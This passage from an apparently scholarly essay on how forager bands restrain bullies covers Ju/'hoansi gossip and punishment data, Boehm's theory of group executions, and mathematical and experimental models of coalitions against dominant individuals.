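Cases like these don't show how often people use each sanction, but Wiessner could count the sanctions in her notes on 308 conversations. She recorded 152 of the conversations in 1974 at four camps in Botswana, some of them at the water hole where Lee had served his ox, and 156 in 1996–97 at two villages in Namibia. In blocks of three or four hours, she took notes on all the talk she heard when more than three people were present. For each conversation she noted who criticized or praised whom, who joined in, and what came of it over the following days, weeks or months.

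Wiessner found punishment in 171 of the conversations and praise in only 22. Just one person received praise for generosity. She thinks the Ju/'hoansi are wary of praise because it can raise one person above the others or imply that a gift has created a debt. Of the 171 cases of punishment, 22% were mocking, joking or pantomime, 41% open criticism, 35% harsh criticism, and 2% criticism with violence.

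Wiessner also compared what people complained about alone and in coalitions, which she defined as three or more people punishing someone together. Some conversations involved several complaints, so the complaints add up to more than 171.

| Subject of complaint | All complaints | Made by coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect of kin | 43 | 12 |
| Repeated stinginess, greed or laziness | 32 | 27 |
| Big-shot behavior | 29 | 29 |
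| Troublemaking | 27 | 21 |
| Keeping apart from the group | 26 | 26 |
| Land and politics | 22 | 21 |
| Drunkenness | 21 | 21 |
| Sexual misconduct | 20 | 17 |
| Jealousy over possessions | 15 | 8 |

Coalitions made all 29 complaints about big shots, while individuals made most of the complaints about neglect of kin. This fits Boehm's account better than the theory of counter-dominance, because the Ju/'hoansi evidently treated showing off as a concern for the whole group. They were more tolerant of idlers, making only five complaints about people who did too little work, although some people in every camp produced far less than others.

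Boehm's argument requires a group to be nearly unanimous, but everyone present joined in only 43 of the 128 cases of group punishment. In the rest, some people sat quietly or talked about something else. Some of them agreed with the criticism but stayed out of it to protect a friendship or show loyalty to a relative. The punishers could manage without these people as long as none of them sided with the offender. Unanimity mattered more when the stakes were high. In 19 of the 43 unanimous cases, people used harsh criticism to try to expel someone or depose a leader.

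Those who stayed out did not suffer for it. Some theorists had proposed that people punish offenders to avoid second-order punishment, which is punishment for failing to punish. Wiessner found no case of it in these conversations and had never seen one in all her years with the Ju/'hoansi.

Wiessner asked people which members of their camp they considered "strong", meaning persuasive, skilled and well connected, and which they considered weak. Strong people were criticized about twice as often as average ones, as we would expect if the Ju/'hoansi were leveling them. But weak people were criticized almost as often as strong ones, which Wiessner attributes to a few low-status women whom others criticized for affairs with men from neighboring Bantu-speaking peoples. Strong people also started about twice as much criticism as anyone else. Boehm's claim that the weak unite against the strong is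 therefore only partly right for the Ju/'hoansi, because strong people did a good deal of the punishing.

Targets showed no visible response to 63% of complaints by individuals and 30% of those by groups. Wiessner also examined the outcomes of 124 cases of group punishment. In 18 of them (15%), the offender visibly reformed or at least expressed an intention to. Eleven cases (about 9%, though she gives 8%) had bad consequences for the punishers, ranging from tense relations to the loss of a member of the camp. Even though few offenders reformed, the sanctions may have been useful in deterring others, but no one could count those people from a record of what offenders did.

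The sample has other limits. Wiessner had taken the notes for a different purpose and didn't choose the settlements or months at random. One offense could set off several conversations, so the 29 complaints about big shots may concern only a few men. Because she listened to larger gatherings, she was bound to hear more group criticism than she would have in ordinary talk. That bias can't easily explain why she heard so many individual complaints about kin at the same gatherings and none about big shots. She also couldn't record people quietly withholding help, and she left out drunken conversations.

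### Why punishing stays cheap

Punishing someone can go badly wrong. The camp may lose a good hunter, relatives may stop sharing, or an argument may turn into a fight that kills bystanders. Wiessner found that the daily costs were low all the same, and she gave seven reasons:

1. Individuals stand up for themselves early, before a private grievance becomes a group matter. When groups do punish, they are small, with about seven adults in the conversation on average, so there is less risk of a fight between factions.
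2. People don't waste effort on hopeless idlers unless they disrupt the camp.
3. Any adult may punish, which spreads the costs across the group.
4. Nobody has to punish. People who expect trouble can stay out of it, and the offender keeps enough friends to remain in the camp and make amends.
5. Nobody is exempt from punishment, so it is hard for a despot to build up enough power to retaliate.
6. Men often let women raise matters that might make men fight. Women started all eight complaints about the sharing of meat, while the men kept quiet and planned to give the offender none of their next kill.
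7. Criticism doesn't ruin a person's reputation unless the offense was terrible, so even strong people put up with jokes. Some get drunk or make fools of themselves to show that they are still one of the group.

These arrangements depend on people being roughly equal and able to move. Wiessner doubted they would be enough in a larger society where people moved less.

Wiessner also wanted to know why anyone punished at all. Some economists argue that people have a trait called strong reciprocity, a willingness to reward fairness and punish unfairness even when doing so leaves them worse off and they have no prospect of getting anything back. Wiessner checked whether self-interest could explain the group cases instead. People weren't joining in for fear of being punished if they stayed out, since nobody was punished for that. They didn't seem to be trying to impress mates or rivals either,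 since young adults of mating age punished least. Loyalty to relatives explained a little, since parents, children and siblings made up 19% of those who joined in but only 10% of the village. She concluded that there was some support for strong reciprocity, but granted that everyone gains from living in a stable and peaceful group. When punishing carries so little risk or effort, even a small share of that gain might be enough to motivate it.

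### When the sanctions fail

Someone has to speak up first, which is dangerous with some offenders. People may be too frightened to criticize a man who has killed several times, or a shaman who they believe can kill by magic. Boehm describes a physically powerful shaman in Greenland who killed repeatedly while the others treated him with great "respect". Milder sanctions don't work in such cases, and some bands resort to killing the offender.

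Among the Ju/'hoansi, the sanctions weakened more generally. Wiessner reported an enormous rise in homicide between 1993 and 2003, though she gave no figures, and wrote that offenders faced few consequences. She blamed rapid change and alcohol for making punishment so burdensome that even people who would normally accept some burden to punish were no longer willing.

The trouble had started earlier around Tsumkwe, where a South African administrator had begun gathering Ju/'hoansi. As many as 900 had settled there by 1973, and by the late 1970s drunkenness and violence were common. People escaped by staying with distant exchange partners for months at a time, but those networks shrank as more people settled in permanent villages. When Lee returned in 1999 to the water hole where he had served the ox, most people had replaced their grass huts with mud-walled houses. Home-brewed beer was in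 steady supply, and some people had become problem drinkers.

Wiessner recorded her later conversations during this decade of rising homicide, but the people in them still criticized one another much as they had in 1974. Mocking and joking had fallen from 26% of cases to 17%, and harsh criticism had risen from 31% to 38%, but the samples are too small for these changes to mean much. The people she listened to were sober. They rarely drank in their villages and often went to Tsumkwe, about 50 kilometers away, to drink. The old sanctions may have kept working in the villages but failed in town, where joking was unlikely to restrain someone who was drunk and violent.

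Wiessner found that even when people were sober, talking did no good once they lost their tempers, and somebody had to hold them back. By the time she wrote, the government was supporting new councils of traditional leaders to deal with offenders whom their neighbors would no longer punish.

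## Killing a dominant with the group's consent

Boehm calls it a domination episode when one man has frightened the others out of using milder sanctions. They do not dare to criticize him, disobey him or even move away, because he may kill whoever acts first. Expelling him may not be realistic either. The anthropologist Patricia Draper, whom Knauft quotes, wrote that outcasts among the !Kung had nowhere else to make a living, so the others had to put up with them or eventually kill them.

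Killing him is also risky. The attempt may fail and leave the attackers with a furious, well-armed enemy. If it succeeds, his brother or son may feel bound to avenge him, and one death may lead to several. Foragers treat killing a member of one's own group as a grave wrong, so whoever does it needs the others to agree beforehand that this killing is justified.

### Four kinds of killing

Boehm sorts killings within a band into four kinds:

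1. **Jealous quarrel.** A man kills another in a rage, often after discovering adultery, and usually leaves the band before the victim's relatives can get to him.
2. **Revenge.** Somebody kills the person who killed his close relative.
3. **Repeated killing by a bully.** A man kills more than once, and the others' fear of him lets him get his way.
4. **Group execution.** The band agrees that the bully must die, and often chooses one person to kill him.

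Leveling is meant to stop bullies, so group execution is the only kind of killing that counts as leveling. A husband who kills out of jealousy has a quarrel with one man and may never try to dominate anyone else. An avenger acts for his family, and would do so whether or not the killer had ever dominated anyone. In a group execution, people with no private grievance help remove a man who has power over them all.

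Some killings don't fit a single category. Peter Freuchen, who lived among the Inuit, knew men in a colony of outcasts who had fled their own bands. One of them took another colonist's wife and taunted the husband, then took a second man's wife and forbade that husband even to speak to her. Eventually one of the two husbands and another man killed him. He was clearly a tyrant, but his killers had an obvious private motive, and there is no mention in the story of the rest of the colony agreeing to the killing.

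*The Dobe Ju/'hoansi* (Lee, 2013) lists 22 killings from 1920 to 1955. All 25 killers were men, and 15 of the deaths happened in feuds. A man named Gau started one of these feuds by killing someone with a spear. His enemies attacked him twice, and he killed a man each time. In the second attack they killed two of his group, including a female bystander. A young man from outside the groups Gau had been fighting finally killed him in a sneak attack. Lee calls Gau unpopular, so many people were probably relieved, but their relief wouldn't show that they had consented to the killing beforehand.

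### The execution of /Twi

Lee describes four deaths as executions, and considers execution the Ju/'hoansi's last resort for ending a string of killings. One took place the day after a man died in a fight. An ally of the dead man's son walked into the killer's camp and killed an older man, whom people blamed for starting the fight, instead of the killer himself. By general agreement, the older man's supporters did not resist. Each side had now lost one person, and both could stop. Both sides had consented to the execution, but its purpose was to settle a feud rather than to remove a tyrant.

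The death of a man named /Twi is much closer to what Boehm had in mind. /Twi killed a man in a spear fight around 1940. After he later killed another, the community ambushed him in full daylight and wounded him badly. He fought back, killing a third man and wounding a woman. (In Lee's narrative he killed three people before the ambush, but the list of cases puts the third death during it.) As he lay dying, all the men shot poisoned arrows into him until, in one person's words, "he looked like a porcupine". Once he was dead, the women as well as the men came up and stabbed his body with spears.

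Lee interprets the stabbing as a symbolic way of sharing responsibility for the death. It may also have had a practical use, since a relative who wanted revenge could not pick out one killer when everybody had taken part.

The casualties help explain why people had waited. Ju/'hoan arrow poison takes 12 to 24 hours to kill a 200-kilogram antelope, so a man shot with a poisoned arrow may still be able to fight. A person who gets prompt treatment has an even chance of surviving. By Lee's account, a bystander to a Ju/'hoan fight was as likely to die as one of the people quarreling.

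Lee wrote that it was as if the community had turned itself into a state for a moment, with power over life and death. Unlike a state, though, the community had no one whose job was to deal with killers, so /Twi's neighbors had to do it themselves. A headman appointed in 1948 held a court at !Kangwa, and the Ju/'hoansi preferred to take serious conflicts there. According to Lee, the court was popular because it freed them from having to settle such conflicts under threat of retaliation. The Dobe area had two more killings, the second in 1955, and then none until the 1970s.

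### Choosing a kinsman

Many bands asked one of the condemned man's own relatives to kill him, which prevented revenge better than stabbing the corpse did. Suppose the man's brother is the person most likely to avenge him. If someone outside the family kills the man, the brother may kill that person, whose own brothers may then seek revenge in turn. If the brother does the killing, the most likely avenger has no one to take revenge on. Asking a relative also tests whether the band agrees, since a family that thinks the sentence unjust is unlikely to carry it out.

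Inuit bands killed repeat murderers. The whole group planned the death, and carefully chosen men, usually the murderer's kinsmen, carried it out. Boehm found similar reports for the Comanche of the North American plains. The Iliaura of Australia instead handed over a quarrelsome man, whom they believed to be strong in magic, to an Arunta party seeking revenge for an earlier wrong. This removed a troublemaker and settled the Arunta's grievance.

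The best figures on whether consent prevents revenge come from the Gebusi of New Guinea, who garden as well as forage. Knauft recorded 84 deaths in which Gebusi killed an accused sorcerer or, in two cases, a member of the accused's family. Only four led to a revenge killing. If the accused had supposedly killed a close relative on his father's side, his own kinsmen executed him. In other cases the killers often waited weeks or months before ambushing the suspect in the forest, and the suspect's relatives nearly always fled. Many of them doubted the charge but would not risk their lives to resist a killing that the rest of the community had approved. After a death in battle, by contrast, the dead man's group did try to take revenge.

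### Inuit and Hadza killings

A group's consent to a killing doesn't show that the victim was a would-be ruler. Alaskan communities put people to death for witchcraft, brutality and habitual adultery. People with a reputation for witchcraft or brutality could terrorize a camp, but Boehm concedes that adultery probably had less to do with power. Knauft adds that Inuit groups also killed chronic liars. Killings in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, fit Boehm's theory more closely, because people there killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them.

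The Hadza case differs because, as Woodburn pointed out, a Hadza man can kill alone and by stealth. His weapons are made for large game, and even the weakest man in camp can use them on a sleeping bully.

But a bully can kill his critics in the same way, and a lone killer needs nobody's consent. Woodburn also reported that the Hadza had no accepted procedure for punishing a murderer. The victim's relatives usually did nothing, especially if the murderer went to live elsewhere for a while. The Hadza are therefore good evidence that ordinary men can kill a domineering man, but poor evidence that a community will agree to do it. The risk of being killed may still keep some men modest, though it should also make people careful about whom they criticize.

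### How often it happened

Boehm found reports of execution in North America, Australia and Africa. He suspected that foragers in Asia and South America also executed upstarts, and that the reports were missing because few fieldworkers there had described behavior in enough detail. He had searched scores of ethnographies to find a few dozen usable reports of sanctions of any kind against upstarts.

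Many of the execution reports came from oral tradition, including stories about neighboring bands. The sources don't always record whether the group had agreed to the killing, so Boehm sometimes had to infer it. These weaknesses could make executions look more common than they were, but colonial rule could have the opposite effect, because people who expected officials to punish them for a killing had good reason to stop or to keep quiet about it. About nine months before Knauft arrived, the Gebusi community he was to live in executed a suspected sorcerer and hid the death from the government.

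Knauft puts the !Kung homicide rate for 1920 to 1955 at 41.9 per 100,000 people a year, which implies a population of about 1,500. The four executions Lee recorded would then amount to roughly one every nine years in the whole population, or one about every 260 years in a single band of fifty. Four cases are too few for a precise rate. But if this estimate is even roughly right, most people would never have taken part in an execution, though people who visited other camps as often as the Ju/'hoansi did would probably have heard of several.

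Boehm later coded reports on forager societies more systematically for his book *Moral Origins* (2012). In *The moral consequences of social selection* (2014), he wrote that foragers aimed their sanctions mainly at selfish, intimidating bullies, and proposed that this had shaped human evolution. His conclusion covers sanctions in general, so we can't infer from it what share of the people bands executed were bullies.

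A broader survey found less of a link between execution and equality. In *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023) recorded the punishments described in one ethnography for each of 131 mostly non-industrial societies. They found evidence of execution in 34% of the societies, physical punishment in 38%, material punishment such as fines in 35%, and damage to reputation in 25%. The last figure is surely too low, since people everywhere gossip about offenders, and Garfield and colleagues suggest that ethnographers miss much of this.

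Execution was more likely to appear in societies with social classes than in egalitarian ones. The estimated probability of a positive association was 87%, which the researchers call moderate evidence. Rulers also execute people. In the East African kingdom of Ganda, for example, a district chief tried people accused of incest, and the penalty was death. Damage to reputation as a punishment was more closely associated with egalitarian societies, which fits the idea that bands rely mostly on talk.

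But execution was also more likely to appear in societies that did not store food, with a probability of 86%. Mobile foragers usually have neither classes nor food stores. The two associations were about equally strong, so they roughly cancel out for a typical band, and the survey gives little reason to expect executions to be rarer or more common there than elsewhere.

The survey is a poor test of Boehm's claim. It covered punishments for adultery, rape, cowardice in war, and breaches of religious and food rules, but not for murder or bullying, so the killing of /Twi would not have counted. It also didn't require community approval, so a husband killing his wife's lover could count as an execution, although Boehm would call it a jealous quarrel.

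### Tyrants or scapegoats

The Gebusi show that a community can kill many people who had done nothing. Knauft traced 394 adult deaths between about 1940 and 1982, and 129 of them, nearly a third, were homicides. Gebusi committed 102 of these homicides, 82 of them against accused sorcerers. In two communities, 11 of the 17 middle-aged men had killed somebody, including some of the mildest men.

The Gebusi believed sorcerers caused every death from sickness. To identify the culprit, a spirit medium held an all-night seance, and everyone took care that the medium had no stake in the result. The suspect then had to cook a large packet with meat or fish inside, and if it did not cook properly, people took that as proof of guilt. Knauft attended many of these inquests and found no objective evidence that anyone had ever made the sorcery bundles the accused had supposedly used.

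Knauft's observations partly support the idea that the accusations kept people equal. Outspoken and assertive men and women seemed much more likely to be accused, particularly as they grew older, while good-humored people were mostly safe. He called killing in such societies "the ultimate leveling mechanism". But his statistics suggest another explanation. Gebusi men ideally exchanged sisters as wives, and accusations were more common between families when one had given a wife and not received one in return, a pattern the Gebusi didn't recognize. Knauft concluded that the killings were ultimately about men's control of marriageable women.

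Both explanations may be partly right, but the marriage pattern is based on a count of cases and the link with assertiveness only on Knauft's impressions. Boehm was therefore wise to leave the Gebusi out of his evidence for deliberate leveling. It is harder to leave out every killing of a supposed sorcerer, because the Inuit made the same kind of accusation. In central Canada, people killed an old woman and her sons after the death of a man who had rejected her. They believed she had used sorcery against him, and nothing in the account suggests that she had dominated anybody.

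Some shamans did use people's fear of magic against them. The Netsilik, an Inuit people of Arctic Canada, once asked a shaman to stop a violent snowstorm. He told them that his guardian spirit needed to have sex with two girls, using his body. One girl's father agreed, but the other's husband refused, saying that spirits cannot have sex with mortals. The Netsilik said that a shaman who wanted a woman was likely to threaten her with illness. A band that killed such a man for sorcery would be right that he was a bully, even though it misunderstood how he harmed people.

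A person called a "sorcerer" in an old report could have been a tyrant, an unpopular old woman or a man whose family owed somebody a bride. The group's consent to a killing doesn't show that the victim was dominant, because a community can agree just as easily to kill someone too weak to threaten it.

### The shaman in Greenland

A group may also fail to kill a dominant man even when it has strong reason to. A powerful Greenland shaman killed repeatedly, but his neighbors had not executed him by the time the reports end. Early Scandinavian explorers in Greenland also described other murderers who had gone unpunished.

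Boehm acknowledged that the shaman was the closest he had found to a counterexample. He supposed that the band had eventually dealt with the man, or else that the Greenland Inuit were an exception. He could be right that the band acted, since the explorers' visits were too short to show what became of the shaman. But no one recorded an execution, so the case doesn't support the theory either.

The shaman refutes the theory if it claims that bands always kill a tyrant promptly, but Boehm's own account of why people hesitate leads us to expect delays. Even /Twi's community waited until he had killed twice. Boehm set his critics a much harder test, saying he knew of no nomadic band in which such a man had ruled for his whole life or passed his power to a successor. By that test, the theory would still hold if a man terrorized his neighbors for fifteen years before they killed him.

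Boehm wrote that he would be happy if someone found a band that had permanently given in to an upstart. Such a case might explain how a few settled foraging peoples, such as the Kwakiutl of North America's Northwest Coast, became hierarchical.

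## How a coalition of weaker individuals can overpower a stronger one

The Greenland shaman's neighbors had good reason to fear facing him alone. Several of them together would have had better odds, and mathematical models can show how much better. Modelers also have to explain why anyone would join the attack, since a successful one rids everyone of the bully, including those who stayed out of it.

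### Strength and numbers

*Dynamics of alliance formation and the egalitarian revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) models a coalition's power as the average strength of its members times the square of their number. Under this square law, ten people of strength 3 have a power of 3 × 10² = 300, equal to one person of strength 300. If power grew only in proportion to numbers, they would equal one person of strength 30 (3 × 10).

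The chance that the first side wins is S1/(S1+S2), where S1 and S2 are the powers of the two sides. Suppose a man of strength 9 faces various numbers of people of strength 3:

| Number of opponents | Their chance under the square law | Their chance if power grows linearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 57% | 40% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 89% | 63% |
| 10 | 97% | 77% |

The square law comes from a theory of warfare associated with Lanchester and Osipov. When everyone in a group can attack at once, greater numbers both shorten the fight and spread the risk of injury. Suppose one attacker would need ten minutes to bring a man down and could expect to receive one wound in that time. Ten attackers would need only one minute, so the man would inflict a tenth of a wound on average. That risk is shared among ten people, so each faces a hundredth of the lone attacker's risk.

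The attackers lose most of this advantage if they have to come at him one at a time. Johnson and MacKay (2015) give the example of the Wagon Box Fight of 1867, in which Crazy Horse's warriors outnumbered American soldiers 25 to 1. Only some of the warriors could fit on the front line, where several soldiers could aim at each of them at once. The soldiers therefore outnumbered the warriors where the fighting took place.

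The formula also implies, oddly, that a lone fighter doubles his power by gaining a helper with no strength at all, because the average strength halves while the square of the number of fighters quadruples. It is best treated as a rough guide, showing that numbers matter more than individual strength. One man is never a hundred times as strong as another, so ten ordinary people should usually beat a stronger man under either rule. The choice of rule matters more when only two or three people are willing to act, as the table shows.

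### How friends become allies

Gavrilets and his co-authors wanted to know how such coalitions could arise among individuals who can't make binding agreements or work out the consequences of joining a fight. They simulated groups of 10, 20 or 30 individuals whose strengths varied at random between 0 and 10. Each individual had an affinity for every other, a number that was positive for friends and negative for enemies. All affinities started at zero, and the simulation then repeated these steps:

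1. Each individual gets into a fight with a randomly chosen other, on average once per unit of time.
2. Every other member of the group has an even chance of noticing the fight.
3. Anyone who notices it considers one of the fighters, picked at random, and may help that one. If not, they consider the other. The chance of helping is 5% at zero affinity, about 51% at an affinity of 6, and below 1% at −4.
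4. The two sides fight, and the formula above gives their chances of winning.
5. Winners' affinity for one another rises by 1, and losers' affinity for one another rises by 0.5. Affinity between opponents falls by 0.5 in both directions.
6. All affinities fade toward zero, losing about half their value in 14 units of time.

In the simulation, individuals' decisions do not depend on which side is likely to win. Gavrilets and colleagues defended this as realistic because an ape or early human would find it very hard to predict the outcome of a fight with many participants and shifting loyalties.

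Alliances didn't always form, but when they did, they appeared suddenly as conditions changed. A small increase in group size, in how many fights people noticed, in how ready they were to join in, or in how long they remembered past fights could take the group from no alliances to at least one whose members always backed each other. People who have won together are more likely to help each other next time, which gives them more shared wins. Bonds fade between fights, so they grow only if shared fights happen often enough to outpace the fading.

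Members of an alliance had nearly equal success, whether they were strong or weak. The group as a whole could still be very unequal, because a person's success now depended on which alliance they belonged to. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* also found a sudden shift to equality, in a model where gossip drives the coalitions. It criticizes the 2008 model for not linking affinities to language, which many scholars think was important in the shift to equality.

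### One alliance for the whole group

Gavrilets and colleagues then added births and deaths to their model. When newcomers started without friends or enemies, a few alliances persisted while their members came and went, much as happens among some wild chimpanzees and dolphins. When children instead inherited their parents' friendships and enmities, members of large alliances won more fights and so had more children, who joined the same alliance. Within several generations, one alliance could absorb the whole group. Everyone then had about the same success, even though some were still far stronger than others.

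In one series of runs, such an alliance repeatedly fell apart soon after absorbing the last outsider. The rate of fighting hadn't changed, but every fight was now between two allies, and the rest had to take sides. As long as one outsider remained, members could still win together against someone they had no ties to. Gavrilets and colleagues calculated that in a group of 20, a single outsider would raise the average affinity within the alliance from 15 to 23.75.

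This result is unpleasant because the model doesn't require the outsider to be a bully. The outsider could equally be a weak person whom nobody likes, and communities such as the Gebusi did kill people who had done nothing wrong. Unlike Boehm's account, the model also has no rule against domination. Equality results from its members helping their friends. Gavrilets and colleagues left out culture and the weighing of drawbacks, and they warned against applying the model too directly to modern people, including hunter-gatherers.

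### When equality is stable

Gavrilets and colleagues proposed that the group-wide alliance is stable if

2αNω²/μ > 10(var δ/(mean δ)² + 1 − ω²)

The symbols mean:

- α: how often each individual gets into a fight
- N: the number of individuals in the group
- ω: the chance that a member notices a fight between two others
- μ: the rate at which affinities fade
- δ: the change in affinity after a fight, which takes four values, one each for winners toward winners, losers toward losers, winners toward losers, and losers toward winners
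- mean δ and var δ: the average and the variance of those four values

The condition is met when the average affinity is more than about three standard deviations above zero, because chance quarrels will then rarely turn a pair of allies into enemies. Gavrilets and colleagues call this a conjecture, though it agreed well with their simulations.

In the standard version of the model, α is 1, ω is 0.5 and μ is 0.05. The four values of δ are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, with an average of 0.125 and a variance of about 0.42. For a group of 20, the left side is 2 × 1 × 20 × 0.25/0.05 = 200, and the right side is 10 × (27 + 1 − 0.25), or about 278. Because the left side is smaller, the alliance should be unstable, and in the simulation it repeatedly grew and collapsed. If memories last twice as long, μ is 0.025 and the left side rises to 400, while the right side doesn't change. With this setting, the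 simulated group settled into lasting equality.

By the same formula, a group of 28 would be stable without longer memory, and so would a group of 20 whose members noticed 59% of fights instead of half. But if losing together made people like each other less by 0.5 instead of more by 0.5, the average of δ would be negative, and Gavrilets and colleagues found that equality can't last in that case.

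The formula favors large groups because they have more fights and so more chances to form bonds. But it holds awareness fixed, and people in a large group probably notice a smaller share of its fights. The formula squares awareness, so if a group doubled in size and awareness halved, the left side would fall by half. *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* uses a different model and reaches the opposite conclusion about size. Forager bands are small, but so are many groups of apes with strict hierarchies, so size alone can't determine whether a group is egalitarian.

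### Why the weak often help the strong

Coalitions can help dominant individuals as well as weaker ones. Ihara (2024) collected 19 sets of observations of coalitions among male monkeys and chimpanzees in *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution*. In 14 of them, high-ranking males joined forces against a lower-ranking one more often than low-ranking males joined forces against a higher-ranking one. In one study of chimpanzees, 8 of 13 coalitions were of low-ranking males against a higher-ranking one, but in another only 5 of 19 were.

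Ihara also modeled three individuals of unequal strength. Two of them fight, and the third decides whether to help one side. If each winner receives the full prize, as when both gain rank, the two weaker individuals never unite against the strongest, because the third party does better on the side more likely to win. They also don't unite if the winners split the prize equally. They may unite only if the winners divide it according to strength.

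Suppose three males with strengths of 5, 4 and 3 are competing for a prize of 100, and losing carries no penalty. Two males fighting together have twice the sum of their strengths. If the middle male helps the strongest, they have an 86% chance of winning, but his share is only 44, so he can expect about 38. If he helps the weakest, their chance is 74% and his share is 57, so he can expect about 42. He does better with the weakest male, who can't take most of the prize.

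We shouldn't rely too heavily on any one model of this kind. Ihara notes that two earlier models, both with perfectly informed and rational players, made quite different predictions about who would side with whom. The risks of leveling among real animals are still an open question, according to Humboldt University of Berlin's *How Animals Reduce Inequality Within Groups*. Boehm's foragers also differ from Ihara's males in what they stand to gain. When a camp gets rid of a bully, even people who took no part in the fight are free of him.

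### Who strikes first

Suppose that getting rid of a bully is worth 10 to each of ten people in a camp, and that a lone attacker runs a risk equivalent to a loss of 20. The camp would gain 100 and lose 20, but no individual gains by attacking alone. If all ten attack and share the risk equally, each loses 2 and gains 10. Each would still prefer to let the other nine do it, which is known as the free-rider problem. It is worst for the person who acts first, because the others may not follow.

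Gavrilets (2012), in *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome*, tried to show how natural selection could favor helping a bully's victim even though the helper never benefits immediately. In his model, one individual finds food and a bully may try to take it. A third individual who sees this can help the owner, but gets none of the food and may be hurt.

The helper can still gain in the long run because reproduction is competitive. Suppose three individuals have 5 units of food each, and the number of offspring each has is proportional to the square of his food. Each can expect to produce a third of the next generation. If one takes all of another's food, the three have 10, 0 and 5 units. The squares are 100, 0 and 25, so the third individual's share drops from a third to a fifth, although he has lost no food. He would gain by preventing the theft even if he used up 1.4 of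 his own 5 units to do it. Gavrilets calls this pressure the "egalitarian drive".

Gavrilets varied how quickly a coalition's power rose with its size and found that the square law was not enough for helping to evolve. Power had to grow at least with the cube of size, so that two partners would match an individual eight times as strong as their average. Helping also evolved more readily in small groups and where hierarchies had been steep. NIMBioS, the institute where Gavrilets worked, announced that helping ensures that everyone's resources remain equal, but in his own slides he reported far fewer acts of bullying without complete equality.

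The model also avoids part of the free-rider problem, because only one bystander sees each theft, and nobody will help if he does nothing. In a camp where ten people see it, each can wait for somebody else to act. Gavrilets expected additional helpers to strengthen the effect. They would make a fight easier to win, but they would also give each bystander more reason to leave it to the others.

### Weapons and stealth

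The biologist Paul Bingham (1999) argued in *Human uniqueness* that early humans became the first animals able to kill adults of their own species reliably from a distance, because they had evolved to throw and club with great skill. A chimpanzee that attacks a rival has to come within reach of his teeth, and only a few can get at him at once. People with stones can surround a man and all attack together, while he can fight back against only one at a time. The risk to each attacker falls steeply, as in the example of the ten attackers. Punishing someone may then be so safe that even a small benefit makes it worthwhile.

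*Throwing stones to kill from distance* (2018), a blog post on the theory, concludes that nobody was so superior that the people he tried to dominate couldn't kill him. In *Human uniqueness self interest and social cooperation*, Okada and Bingham (2008) modeled when self-interested individuals benefit from using coercion. They found that the requirements were strict and concluded that, among land animals, apparently only humans had met them.

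Bingham went much further, using the theory to explain human intelligence and even the growing size of political units. It is hard to believe that one cause explains so much, and the simpler claim about the risks of attacking doesn't depend on it. Even that claim has limits, since /Twi's neighbors attacked him together and still suffered casualties. Bullies have weapons too, so weapons reduce the advantage of strength without necessarily making anyone safer.

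Stealth makes the attack itself less dangerous for the attacker, so one Hadza with a bow may be able to do what would otherwise take ten men. He still risks revenge afterward, so he may need the others' consent more than their strength.

### When technology favors one side

Stones and spears made people more equal because nearly everyone could get them. Gavrilets and colleagues suggested that later technology had the opposite effect. As the first civilizations emerged, the outcome of conflicts may have come to depend less on coalition size and more on who controlled weapons, information and food. Individuals would then differ much more in power, the square law would no longer apply, and equality would become unstable.

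Suppose technology gives one party a strength of 3,000 while everyone else remains at 3. Under the square law, 32 opponents are enough to match that party, because 32² is slightly more than the 1,000-fold difference in strength. If power grows linearly with numbers, it takes 1,000 opponents. If additional opponents contribute nothing, because the weapon can hit all of them at once or they can't reach its owner, no number is enough. A great advantage in strength is therefore less dangerous to the others than losing the ability to combine, and this distinction also matters for a leading AI developer. Gavrilets and colleagues offered their account of early states as speculation and did not simulate it.

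### Talk, and three experiments

Talking lets people find out who would support them before they take a serious risk. Somebody who complains mildly about a bully and gets no agreement can drop the subject. Wiessner found that the Ju/'hoansi usually kept the risks of criticism low, but her notes couldn't show what people would have done under a different leader. Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues tested this in three experiments in *Banding together to avoid exploitation* (2024).

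The first study involved 352 students at a Dutch university, in 58 groups of four to seven. They played the executives of an advertising firm whose head wanted a merger. The researchers gave the role of head to students who had scored high on either the desire for authority or the desire for admiration. After private and group discussions, everyone voted on the merger by secret ballot. For each additional point the leader had scored on the seven-point dominance scale, there was about a third of a vote more against the merger. This is weak evidence about bullying, because the researchers measured what the leaders wanted, not how they behaved. Voting against a merger is also much less drastic than removing a leader.

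In the second, 400 online workers each believed they had joined two other workers under a leader called Anton, who would decide their bonuses. Some read a boastful, threatening message from him, and others read a more helpful one. They could vote to replace him, but the vote had to be unanimous, and if it failed he would learn who had opposed him. On a seven-point scale, the average wish to replace him was 4.25 after the threatening message and 2.00 after the helpful one.

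The researchers invented the other workers and wrote their replies. Before voting, participants under the threatening Anton received a reply complaining about him, while those under the helpful Anton received one about working together. These replies may partly explain the difference in the final votes. But participants had shown more interest in gossiping about the threatening Anton before any reply arrived.

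In the third experiment, 247 real pairs could chat for five minutes about a leader they had only read about. He was supposed to control much of the money in a game they were about to play. They could accept him, send him a message, leave for another group or vote to reject him. Rejection succeeded only if both voted for it, and a lone challenger would be exposed. Of the 129 pairs with a dominant leader, 27 removed him, while none of the 118 pairs with a leader described as skilled and cooperative did. In 22 of those 27 pairs, the partners had explicitly agreed in the chat to remove him.

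The free-rider problem appeared in another 16 pairs with a dominant leader, where the challenge failed because only one partner voted to reject him. These were more than a third of the 43 pairs in which anyone voted to reject him. In the remaining 86 pairs, two-thirds of the total, nobody did. On average, people under the dominant leader still preferred accepting him to rejecting him.

Ronay and colleagues describe gossip as an answer to the first-mover problem, and the chats support this view. But the chats don't show that gossip would be enough against a dangerous man, because the participants were strangers playing for small sums and the experiment ended before any leader could retaliate.

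A leader can also disrupt the communication that coalitions need. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* (Ronay, 2025) reviews experiments in which people inclined to dominance withheld information when their position was insecure, ostracized talented members and kept subordinates apart to prevent alliances. It also cites a study of millions of Chinese social media posts, in which King and colleagues found that censors tolerated criticism of the state but removed posts that encouraged collective action. In the 2008 model, such tactics would lower awareness. Halving awareness from 0.5 to 0.25 would cut the left side of the stability condition from 200 to 50.

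### Avoiding the bully

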